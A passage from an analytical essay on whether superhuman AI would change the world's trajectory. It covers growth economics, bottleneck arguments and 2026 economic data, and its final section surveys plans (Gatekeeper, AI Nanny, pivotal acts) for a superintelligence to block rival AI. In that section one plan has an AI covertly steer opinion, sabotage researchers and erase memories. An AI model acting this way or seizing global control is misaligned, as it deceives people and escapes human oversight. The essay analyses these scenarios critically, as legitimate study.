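where *Y* is output, *K* is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI workers, and *β* measures how much output rises when machines multiply. If an economy spends a fixed share of output on machines and another fixed share on research, growth accelerates when

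$$\beta + \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1.$$

The left-hand side measures how much output eventually grows when investment doubles. More machines contribute *β*, and better technology contributes *λ/(1 − φ)*. For the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu take the second term to be about 0.32, based on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. While production still needs people, machines contribute about 0.3, and the sum is 0.62. Doubling the investment in machines and research then raises output by a factor of only 2⁰·⁶², or about 1.5, so reinvestment alone cannot sustain the growth rate. If machines can replace people throughout the economy, *β* may be close to 1, which makes the sum about 1.32. Doubling both kinds of investment then eventually makes output about 2.5 times as large. The larger output pays for the next doubling sooner, so growth speeds up, as it would for any *β* above 0.68.

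Growth could be very fast even if technology stood still. Erdil and Besiroglu also model an economy that makes no discoveries and only builds more AI workers and other machines. Using the estimate of 15,000 dollars per AI worker, they find that output would grow by more than 30% a year if the economy saved and invested at least 20% of its income, which is within the range that Western countries have managed. But this result depends heavily on the cost per worker. By the same formula, 30% growth would require saving about 62% of income at 75,000 dollars per worker, and all of it at 150,000 dollars.

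In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about even odds that widespread automation would cause "explosive" growth, which they define as growth above 30% a year, by 2100. They warn against high confidence because all growth models, including theirs, are based on economies that have never grown nearly that fast. Smaller changes could also end the status quo. Growth of 10% a year, though far short of explosive, would multiply output by more than 17 in thirty years.

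*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI research. It uses *A* for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. On one measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has since fallen by a factor of 700. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which in turn helps to find better algorithms. The paper calls the acceleration in algorithmic progress self-sustaining if it would continue while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. This requires a 1% rise in *A* to increase the yearly improvement in *A* by more than 1%, counting both the direct effect of earlier discoveries and the help from better AI.

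They then estimate how close AI research is to that point. To reach it, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. On this rough calculation, the acceleration would fade if staff and computing power stopped growing, though Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising. Full automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion either, because progress could still keep slowing if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

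METR's finding of a doubled pace does not show that AI research has passed the threshold, because progress can speed up while still depending on growing inputs from outside. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation would put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. The economic argument doesn't need AI research to pass the threshold, since AI that is already superhuman could speed up growth if people just kept building more computers to run it. Cunningham and colleagues raise a different risk to the argument, that AI might improve rapidly at narrow tasks such as optimizing algorithms without becoming much better at the rest of the economy's work.

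### Whether the old course could return

The last premise, that nothing restores the old course, gets little attention in this literature, perhaps because discoveries seem permanent. But under the equation for ideas, technological growth can slow sharply if AI research stops. Suppose research effort doubles every year for ten years, and people then permanently switch off the AI researchers, so that effort returns to the path of 4% annual growth it would have followed without them. With *λ* = 1 and *φ* = −2, the growth of technology falls from about 23% a year to about 0.03%, because the easier ideas have already been found and only the human workforce is left to look for harder ones.

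A century after the burst began, technology is still 27% above where it would have been without AI, but after two centuries the difference is below 1%. Diminishing returns to research therefore bring technology back toward its old path, but very slowly. For most of the first century, people would live in a richer world whose technology had almost stopped advancing, so neither the world's state nor its trend would match the present.

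Growth could quickly return to its old rate if AI gives the economy a single boost. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a short period of rapid automation that sharply raises output, after which growth might slow again. Decades later, growth rates might look normal, but the economy would be far larger, and people might have entirely different jobs or none.

The equation also covers only technology. If a government used ten years of superhuman research to disarm its rivals, switching the AI off would not give those rivals their power back. A company that had replaced its staff with AI might not rehire them. The world could return to its old course only if people could reverse many such changes and chose to do so.

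They would also have reasons not to switch AI off. Suppose two neighboring countries started with the same level of technology, and one went back to 1.3% growth in technology while the other continued at 23% and kept its discoveries to itself. After ten years, the first would have about a ninth of the other's technology. An agreement to switch AI off would have to hold despite that incentive in every country able to run it.

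## Whether bottlenecks could keep change at its usual pace

The growth equation leaves out everything that happens between a discovery and its use. Somebody has to turn the discovery into a product, test it, get permission to sell it and persuade people to change how they work. If AI can't speed up those steps, superhuman AI could arrive and even spread widely while the economy kept growing about as fast as before. Computer scientists who study how people take up AI and economists who model automation have both worked this idea out in detail.

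### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI affects the world only once people deploy it, so even a sudden jump in ability could take decades to have its full effect. In their terms, invention is the development of new AI methods such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, and it may require firms to reorganize and societies to change their norms and laws.

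Narayanan's favorite precedent is the electrification of factories, which he described in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) at a machine-learning conference. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine that drove all the machinery through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing steam with electric power and changing nothing else, which did not work. The gains came when they rearranged the whole building around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers, which took 40 years. Narayanan thinks the equivalent reorganization for AI has hardly begun, even in software.

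Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption should be slower still. Narayanan's team measured how reliable AI agents are, including whether they succeed at the same tasks every time and can tell when they have failed. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that fails unpredictably 30% of the time needs someone to check everything it does, whereas one that always fails at the same 30% of tasks is useful for the other 70%. Regulation also forbids some productive uses of AI, often for good reasons, and institutions can be slow to change even when the delay does harm. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

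The guide also explains that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Only evidence about AI's effects can test it.

Software development is a good example of how much the remaining steps matter. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging code, and delivering a product that someone understands well enough to answer for. Coding agents speed up only the middle part, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. If AI makes a share *s* of a job instantaneous and leaves the rest untouched, the whole job speeds up by a factor of at most

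$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI could instantly do the work that takes up a third of software development time, software would arrive one and a half times as fast. The limit is twofold if that share is 50%, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%, so most of the possible gain comes from speeding up the last few percent.

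The formula covers how long one job takes, but not how many jobs can run at once. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. If AI could design drugs instantly, they would still have to go through trials, but it could supply hundreds to test at the same time. Little would change for a decade or so, and then new treatments would arrive in large numbers, limited mainly by how many patients and hospitals could take part. Trials can also go much faster when governments want them to. The first Covid-19 vaccines went from design to emergency authorization in less than a year.

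### Doubts about superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Chaos makes it impossible to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster, and Narayanan believes that a surprising number of tasks have similar limits, which people are already close to. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people who use simple software at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that in most other tasks, knowledge and tools limit people rather than biology, and that better AI gives people better tools.

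Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that human abilities evolved on the savanna, where survival didn't require the best possible forecasting, so there is no reason to think those abilities are at their maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that Alexander had missed their point, since they had never treated human ability as fixed by biology.

They may well be right about elections. But the argument for a changed world requires only that a very large number of AIs do research about as well as good researchers do, not that AI forecasts elections better than anyone. And if AI never outperforms the best people at most cognitive work, then superhuman AI never arrives, which is different from its arriving and changing little.

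Narayanan has a more specific doubt about AI's creativity. In July 2026 he thought language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that people associate with great discoveries. AI has since proved famous open conjectures, which makes this harder to believe, at least in mathematics. The case for bottlenecks is stronger without this claim, because its proponents can then grant AI any ability at all and ask what else has to happen for the world to change.

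### Weak links

Economists make a similar argument by modeling production as a large set of tasks. In a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, bottlenecks can restrain growth even after machines have taken over many of the tasks, but growth can still explode if AI automates everything in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build on this work in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

Tasks are "weak links" if output depends on all of them, as a restaurant depends on cooking, serving and washing up. A number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited cooking still can't serve a single table. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

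$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

When *σ* is 1/2, the exponent is 1 and this becomes the simple formula for speeding up a job. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value, which makes the gains much smaller:

| Share of costs automated | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (half of all labor) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
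| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The middle row is Jones and Tonetti's rough stand-in for automating all cognitive work. They put the gain at 18% when *σ* is 0.3, though the formula gives 19%. Infinitely good cognitive work would therefore make the economy less than a fifth larger, which is probably the most striking number in the case for an unchanged world.

The estimated gain is so low partly because the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, so people who used to do cognitive work contribute nothing afterwards. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labor in those jobs would double. With the same stock of machines, the model would then give a gain of about 48%. It's unclear how many people could switch successfully, for example from lawyer to electrician, but surely some could.

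The effect on growth depends on how long the gain takes to arrive. A 19% gain spread over 30 years adds about 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, which would be hard to notice. A 48% gain adds 1.3 points. A doubling adds about 2.3 points, enough to raise growth from 2% to 4.4%. Output after 30 years would then be 3.6 times its starting level instead of 1.8 times. So even if bottlenecks limited AI's whole contribution to a doubling of output, growth could still be unusually fast for a generation. That might still count as a status quo trajectory, since 4.4% is slightly below the pace Bostrom extrapolated from the late twentieth century.

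The best evidence for weak links is historical. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines performed 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They also estimate that, on any given task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, by their estimates, productivity (output relative to all inputs) would have grown at least 87% less since then. Although automation contributed this much to growth, growth stayed steady rather than accelerating.

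These estimates depend heavily on uncertain dates for when each task was automated. Jones and Tonetti got the dates by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what those dates imply, the estimate of how much faster machines improved than people in private business falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1.

They then use the model to simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in that version becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

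The slow simulation is the closest thing in this literature to a detailed picture of a world on its present course. But it assumes that machines keep improving at their historical pace, and the dispute is over whether superhuman AI would change that pace. The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, well above actual US growth, so it doesn't describe the present.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to their views on weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) replies from the optimists' side to a version of the model in which the fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040. It argues for at least 30%, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Both sides could accept the same formula and still disagree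 this much, because projected growth depends heavily on how soon the last tasks are automated.

Weak links might also make AI more dangerous. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that when a whole chain depends on its weakest link, damage to one link can be very harmful. Someone could use AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Bottlenecks that slow growth would not protect against that kind of change.

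### The economy in 2026

By late 2026 AI had proved famous conjectures and could pass many expert tests. If these abilities quickly raised economic output, official statistics should show some sign of it.

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The higher figure in the headline of The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) is one quarter's change expressed as an annual rate, and quarterly figures are volatile. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

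AI may explain some of the improvement, but the timing doesn't fit very well. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, in the Polish newspaper Parkiet, gives the bureau's revised figures for productivity growth as 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. Growth therefore slowed from 2024 to 2025, while AI improved rapidly.

The pattern is similar for total output. Forecasters expect the American economy to grow by 2.6% in 2026 and by 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, as The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) reports, partly because growth in AI investment is passing its peak. Some of AI's contribution to output so far has evidently come from building data centers, which adds to output whether or not they turn out to be useful.

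AI's effect on employment is less clear. The United States added 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026). Economists it cites mostly blamed trade and immigration policy, though they also thought that firms investing heavily in AI were unsure how many workers they would need. Layoffs have not surged; in September 2026 they were little changed at 1.6 million, and there were 7.5 million job openings. Goldman Sachs's chief US economist, David Mericle, does not expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028. The number of radiologists has grown, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that the profession would nearly disappear.

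Labor's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. We would expect such a fall if machines were replacing people. But capital's share of income, as Jones and Tonetti measure it, had already risen from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, before AI was in wide use at work.

These figures don't show a break in trend that anyone could confidently attribute to AI, and few economists forecast a dramatic one. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarizes a survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. Respondents considered three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, and in the moderate one they expected AI to add just 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. Even if AI came close to human-level general intelligence, only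 people in the AI industry expected growth above 4%.

Forecasts about jobs are more pessimistic. In a World Economic Forum survey of chief economists, 57% expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs over ten years and 32% expected a gain, according to IT-Online's *Resilience could waver on asset prices, debt, geoeconomic tensions* (2026). In a later Forum survey, from August 2026, 97% expected AI use to rise within a year and 69% expected meaningful productivity gains, according to Gulf News' *WEF survey*. An economist could call half a percentage point "meaningful", so this is consistent with the other forecasts.

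Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the effects are only delayed, and that growth will respond once firms have reorganized. Alternatively, AI may have sped up only the tasks that were easy to speed up, and the remaining tasks could put a lasting limit on total output, holding it roughly where it was.

The measurements may also be wrong. Output statistics count what people pay for, so the proof of a famous conjecture adds almost nothing to them. But this is unlikely to hide a transformation. If productivity were growing by 5% a year instead of the measured 2.1%, the official figures would have missed nearly 9% of output within three years. The error could just as easily be in the tests of AI, which mostly measure accuracy and not the unpredictable failures that make an agent hard to use.

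A lag is probably the best of these explanations, because it fits the history of electricity and needs no unusual assumptions. But in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, a future with permanent weak links looks the same for 75 years as one in which machines eventually do everything. The figures for 2026 show that great intellectual ability doesn't have to transform an economy quickly, but it could still do so later.

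### Whether the bottlenecks would last

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*) disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to AI progress. The dispute matters most for superhuman AI, which could help remove the bottlenecks itself. Unlike an electric motor, it could help a factory owner plan a new layout, train the staff and write the permit application. A new company could avoid reorganizing by building its operations around AI from the first day.

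Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some kinds of work for decades, such as looking after dementia patients at night, rewiring old buildings, teaching kindergarten, handling difficult business negotiations and playing professional sports. Automating rewiring would take a dexterous robot, which AI that does nearly all research would presumably help to build. Negotiation is cognitive work, which superhuman AI does better than people by definition. Kindergarten and sports may stay human because parents and fans want them to. No invention removes that kind of bottleneck, but a preference for human athletes doesn't slow the construction of factories.

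Competition also gradually reduces bottlenecks. Suppose two firms do the same work, but people handle 10% of the steps at one and 1% at the other. By the simple formula, the first can become at most ten times as fast as before, and the second at most a hundred times. Customers who care about speed would choose the second unless its mistakes were expensive or the law required more human involvement. Countries face the same pressure if one permits automation that another forbids.

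Narayanan answers that people can refuse. He considers a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI does what its makers intended, and hopes that policy and politics will prevent it. They might, but a bottleneck that people choose to keep is much less dependable than one caused by chaos or the speed of human biology, because everyone with a strong reason to remove it would have to be persuaded or stopped, year after year.

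### An equilibrium or a slow transition

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly open that they are describing a slow transition. When the *AI 2027* writers asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much as it did in 2025, but they have declined to say the same of 2035 or 2045. Narayanan calls AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is Karnofsky's bar for transformative AI, and expects people to have fundamentally reorganized work within a couple of decades. Neither he nor Kapoor expects progress to stop there, and they say they do not know what would come next. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets them as predicting a gradual path to AI that can substitute for people in much of what they do, and reasonably concludes that "normal" is the wrong word for it.

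The weak-link model has something like an equilibrium. As machines get better at the automated tasks, those tasks become cheap, and people spend more of their income on what machines still can't do. Growth then falls back toward the rate at which people improve at the remaining work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it means that even an enormous burst of automation eventually stops raising the growth rate.

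However, the world it leads to is very different from today's. In the version where machines never take over the last few tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, a quarter of its recent rate. Jones and Tonetti chose that figure largely by introspection, so it could easily be wrong, but the other results don't depend on it. Machines do all but the last few tasks in practically unlimited quantities, nearly all income goes to labor, and everyone who works does one of the few remaining jobs. An economist who looked only at the growth rate might call this stagnation, even though almost nothing about how people made their living would be familiar to someone from the 2020s.

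Even this equilibrium needs tasks that machines can never do at any price. If a task is merely expensive to automate, wages for it rise as it becomes scarce, and firms switch to machines once people cost more. A tighter bottleneck also increases what someone can earn by removing it.

Bottlenecks are therefore much better evidence that the world could stay recognizable for some decades after superhuman AI arrives than that its present course could be permanent. To make it permanent, someone would have to deliberately keep the bottlenecks in place and be able to stop everyone who would profit from removing them.

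## Using superhuman AI only to block rivals

Keeping bottlenecks in place against everyone who wants to remove them would take an enormous amount of work, but superhuman AI might be able to do it. Whoever controls the most capable system could use it solely to keep others from building a comparable one. If this worked, superhuman AI would exist without adding vast numbers of artificial researchers and workers to the world. The argument for a changed world would then fail at its third premise, that someone who can use such AI widely will do so.

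### Five plans for blocking

Several writers have described plans roughly like this. They differ in who decides (the AI or its owners), what is blocked and for how long, and what else the AI does.

In the purest version of this idea, the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another one while interfering as little as possible (*Life 3.0*, 2017). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than people, to keep the world safe while humanity works out how to build something better (*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, 2011). Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, objects that Goertzel's system would itself be superintelligent and hard to control, and suggests that a government could do the same job with less general AI.

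In 2019 Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, described a "pivotal tool", an AI that performs one limited but decisive task and then waits for further instructions. The word "pivotal" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and other AI alignment researchers. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. One of its examples is using a limited AI to prevent anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence.

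| Plan | Who decides | What it blocks | How long it lasts | What else the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | The AI | Any other superintelligence | Forever | Nothing |
| AI Nanny | The AI, within built-in limits | Any technology that threatens its mission | 200 years | Fights disease, involuntary death and scarcity |
| Narrow AI nanny | A government | Unauthorized AI research | Until a safe path appears, if one does | Polices biological, nuclear and other global risks |
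| Pivotal tool | The operators | Whatever they choose, such as rival projects | One task at a time | Whatever they ask for next |
| Pivotal act (blocking version) | The operators | Hostile superintelligences | Preferably a limited time | Nothing beyond the act |

Only the Gatekeeper fully qualifies as blocking-only, and no person controls it once it is running. This helps the block last, because human owners and all their successors would have to keep choosing it, whereas the Gatekeeper's designers would build in its goal so that it survived every later improvement to the system. But it also means nobody could correct a mistake in the goal. Goertzel answers only "Oops" when he considers what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw in the Nanny just after its launch, when it was too late to undo.

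A commenter on Dai's post suggested that human operators might order the AI to provide the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future while "minimizing disruption to the current world order / status quo". This is almost exactly the outcome in question, but the commenter left the AI to work out how to achieve both aims at once.

### Most of the authors wanted a pause

None of the five recommends a permanent block. Tegmark describes one in a survey of twelve possible futures and gives arguments for and against it. He expects support from religious people who object to building a machine with godlike powers, and from people who want humanity to stay in charge of its own future. Critics could answer that the Gatekeeper would permanently end technological progress, and might confine humanity to the Solar System if settling other stars required superintelligence.

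Goertzel's argument depends on the block being temporary. He thinks nobody can halt technological progress, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely transform the world. Because he considers a permanent or very long restriction on new technology undesirable, the Nanny must hand over control within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. He admits the idea is "odious" but says the same of government, and suspects the Nanny might be the best realistic option.

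If the 200 years ran out before anyone had solved the hard problems, Goertzel suggests that people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. Enough renewals would make the block permanent, even though nobody had chosen a permanent one. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a Nanny designed either to delay runaway machine intelligence or to prevent it forever.

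Turchin also calls for "temporary ways" to prevent superintelligence, but the last step of his plan is either to develop advanced AI slowly by some safe path or to ban it. He says he does not recommend the plan, that it could be immoral, and that peaceful cooperation between countries through the United Nations would be much better. He still concludes that the plan might be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence.

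Yudkowsky wants a pivotal act because he expects that if the first group to build a very capable AI doesn't stop the others, one of them will soon destroy the world. Arbital expresses hope that a block would be needed "only temporarily", and describes other acts that would give researchers decades to solve the alignment problem. Dai listed the pivotal tool as one of several ways AI might turn out well, and noted that it needs a large lead over competitors and relies heavily on its operators' good judgment.

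Most of these are plans for what Ord calls a delay. The world might look much the same during the delay, but its main purpose is to make a later transformation safer.

### What a block would leave alone

Even the Gatekeeper's world is very different from the 2020s. In Tegmark's description, robots with slightly less than human intelligence are everywhere, and some people have merged with machines. He introduces the Gatekeeper as a way to protect an "egalitarian utopia" that has abolished property. The Gatekeeper blocks only superintelligence, so people can still use any AI below that level.

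A holder who wanted to keep the economy familiar would have to set the limit much lower. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that systems well short of superhuman can already speed up research, so the holder would have to suppress products that companies already sell and millions of people use. A lower limit would also give more people a reason to break it and require the holder to monitor more ordinary activity.

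The Gatekeeper would also act only against rival superintelligences. Tegmark points out that it wouldn't try to stop people from causing great suffering or even going extinct. Even if it blocked every rival, wars, pandemics, a shrinking population or some other radical technology could still take civilization off its present course.

Goertzel and Turchin avoid some of these problems by giving the system wider duties. Goertzel's Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and would control a massive number of robots, and he concedes that installing it would "sort of" require a world government. The more such a system did to keep the world safe, the less it would resemble one used only to block rivals.

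Turchin also argues that an enforcer that never develops more advanced AI may fail to foresee new dangers, while one that does develop it has to keep the new AI under control. A holder that used its AI only to block rivals would face this choice as soon as outsiders found methods its system couldn't recognize. It might need a permanent research program just to keep up, which would itself be a major use of superhuman AI.

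### What enforcement would require

An enforcer would first have to find every serious project. Turchin imagines an "AI police" with monitoring equipment in every research center capable of dangerous work. He compares its work to what intelligence agencies already do, but with complete coverage. He worries that the people who run such a system are hard to watch and would be well placed to build a forbidden AI themselves.

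Chips are probably the easiest thing to monitor, since the most advanced ones come from a few factories. Research is harder to monitor because a paper in mathematics or neuroscience could make dangerous AI cheaper to build, even if it was written without AI in mind. Talent is harder still, because experts keep their knowledge after a ban and can move, teach or work in secret.

Tegmark's Gatekeeper would deal with researchers as gently as it could. It would start by spreading ideas that made superintelligence unpopular, then discourage or distract anyone who still pursued it, and sabotage their work only if that failed. It might also erase researchers' memories of their progress without them noticing. These methods are the least disruptive in that few people would be aware of them, but an AI that shaped public opinion and edited memories would still have more control over people than any government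 has ever had.

A government can shut down a company, but nobody can routinely overrule a powerful government that thinks AI is vital to its security. AI researcher Andrew Critch suggested that many institutions could jointly build a worldwide defense against dangerous AI. In an exchange in the comments on Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Yudkowsky asked who would run the "world global dictatorship" behind this defense, how it would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. Yudkowsky said he used drastic examples of pivotal acts on purpose, because vague plans sound less frightening than they are.

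Other commenters there doubted that the monitoring could be secure. There would be too much of it for people to do by hand, so software would have to recognize dangerous AI. That is a complicated task, and complicated software is hard to protect from intruders. False alarms would also matter, especially if the suspected project was in a country that had never accepted the system.

The required accuracy is daunting. Suppose people start *n* serious secret projects every year, and the enforcer catches each one with probability *q*. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none escapes in *T* years is

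$$q^{nT}.$$

If rivals started ten projects a year and the enforcer had a 99% chance of catching each, the block would have about a 37% chance of lasting ten years and almost no chance of lasting a century. For a 90% chance of lasting a century, the enforcer could miss only about one project in 9,500. That might be achievable, because the enforcer could have several chances to catch each project. Five checks that each caught 90% of projects would together miss one in 100,000, provided they failed independently. They might not, because competent people running a secret project would look for a single way to evade all five.

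Yudkowsky and Turchin disagree about whether blocking rivals would take superhuman AI. In a passage that Critch quotes with approval, Yudkowsky argues that any AI weak enough to be safe just because it is weak would be too weak to stop everyone else. Turchin thinks narrow AI in the hands of a major government could be enough. If Turchin is right, governments could impose the block before anyone had superhuman AI. The result would resemble Tegmark's "1984" scenario, which Conn (2017) summarizes in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* as a human-led surveillance state that permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. Superhuman AI would then never arrive, so we could not find out whether the world's trajectory would stay roughly the same after its arrival.

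### The falling cost of dangerous AI

Even a block that worked well at first would get harder to maintain. As methods improve, developers need less computing power to train a system with a given level of ability. If a dangerous system takes *N₀* operations to train today, and methods improve by a factor of *a* each year, then after *t* years it takes

$$N(t) = \frac{N_0}{a^{\,t}}.$$

If a system needs 10²⁶ operations today and restrictions on research hold efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, the requirement falls 58-fold in ten years, to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. After twenty years it is about 3 × 10²². The 1.5-fold rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured progress under a worldwide ban.

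Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that each dollar of hardware performs 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year. At that rate, a project initially needs about $50 million worth of hardware running for a year. That much hardware requires a building, a large power supply and suppliers who will know about the order. After ten years the same project needs about $870,000 worth, and after twenty years $15,000, which is less than many people spend on a car. These figures assume that chips never get cheaper.

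Without restrictions, methods have improved much faster. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, the first 58-fold fall would take less than two and a half years. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year based on figures from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Operations needed after ten years | Hardware needed to perform them in a year |
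|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | $19 million |
| 1.5-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | $870,000 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.0 × 10²² | $5,200 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | less than $1 |

It seems unlikely that anyone could train a dangerous AI with the 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations in the last row, which one person's brain performs in about half an hour by Erdil and Besiroglu's figure. Sixfold improvement presumably can't continue for ten years from today's level, even with no restrictions. But the second row assumes a much smaller reduction, which leaves the requirement at about what a brain performs in 58 years.

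The decline could also level off. If the rate of improvement started at 1.5-fold a year and then shrank continuously by 10% a year, all future improvement would add up to the same 58-fold fall, and the requirement would never drop below 1.7 × 10²⁴. Enforcement would then get harder, but only up to a limit. To slow improvement in this way, an enforcer would probably have to restrict research into better methods as well as the use of large computers.

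Blocking could still work as rival AI gets cheaper to build, because the enforcer can copy its own AI to do more of the watching, but it would tend to become more intrusive. An enforcer that began by inspecting a few very large data centers would later need access to the computers of ordinary businesses, and eventually perhaps to those in people's homes. There would also be more attempts as they became affordable. With 10,000 secret projects a year instead of ten, the enforcer could miss no more than about one in 9.5 million if it were to have a 90% chance of blocking them all for a century.

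### Enforcement would itself change the world

The central objection to using superhuman AI only to block rivals is that anyone able to do so everywhere would already have changed who holds power. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls such a world order a "singleton" and defines it as one with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

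A fully effective blocker would almost certainly meet both conditions. Rival superhuman AI would be the most serious threat to its supremacy, and by assumption the blocker can prevent it. The blocker might have no interest in taxes or borders, but the definition requires only the ability to control them. A government strong enough to refuse a demand for territory could presumably also refuse to admit inspectors or give up its chips, and no government could do that if the blocker were fully effective.

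Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for one that people hardly notice. He writes that a superintelligent machine could be "virtually undetectable" in daily life, acting only to enforce certain background conditions such as security. A singleton could also contain many independent groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Under such an arrangement, people might still go to work, vote and pay taxes to the same governments, and a chart of population and output might show no break.

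Whether this counts as an unchanged world depends on whether power is one of the attributes that make up its trajectory. The loss of independence would be less new for many small countries, since stronger powers already limit which weapons they can build. For the United States or China, it would be a drastic change. No government would have the final say over its own defense, and elected leaders would govern with someone else's permission.

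Arbital likewise compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A joker that permanently stopped any ace from being drawn would be "astronomically significant", though not necessarily good. Arbital also lists a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case of an event this significant. A permanent block would probably need something close to such a government.

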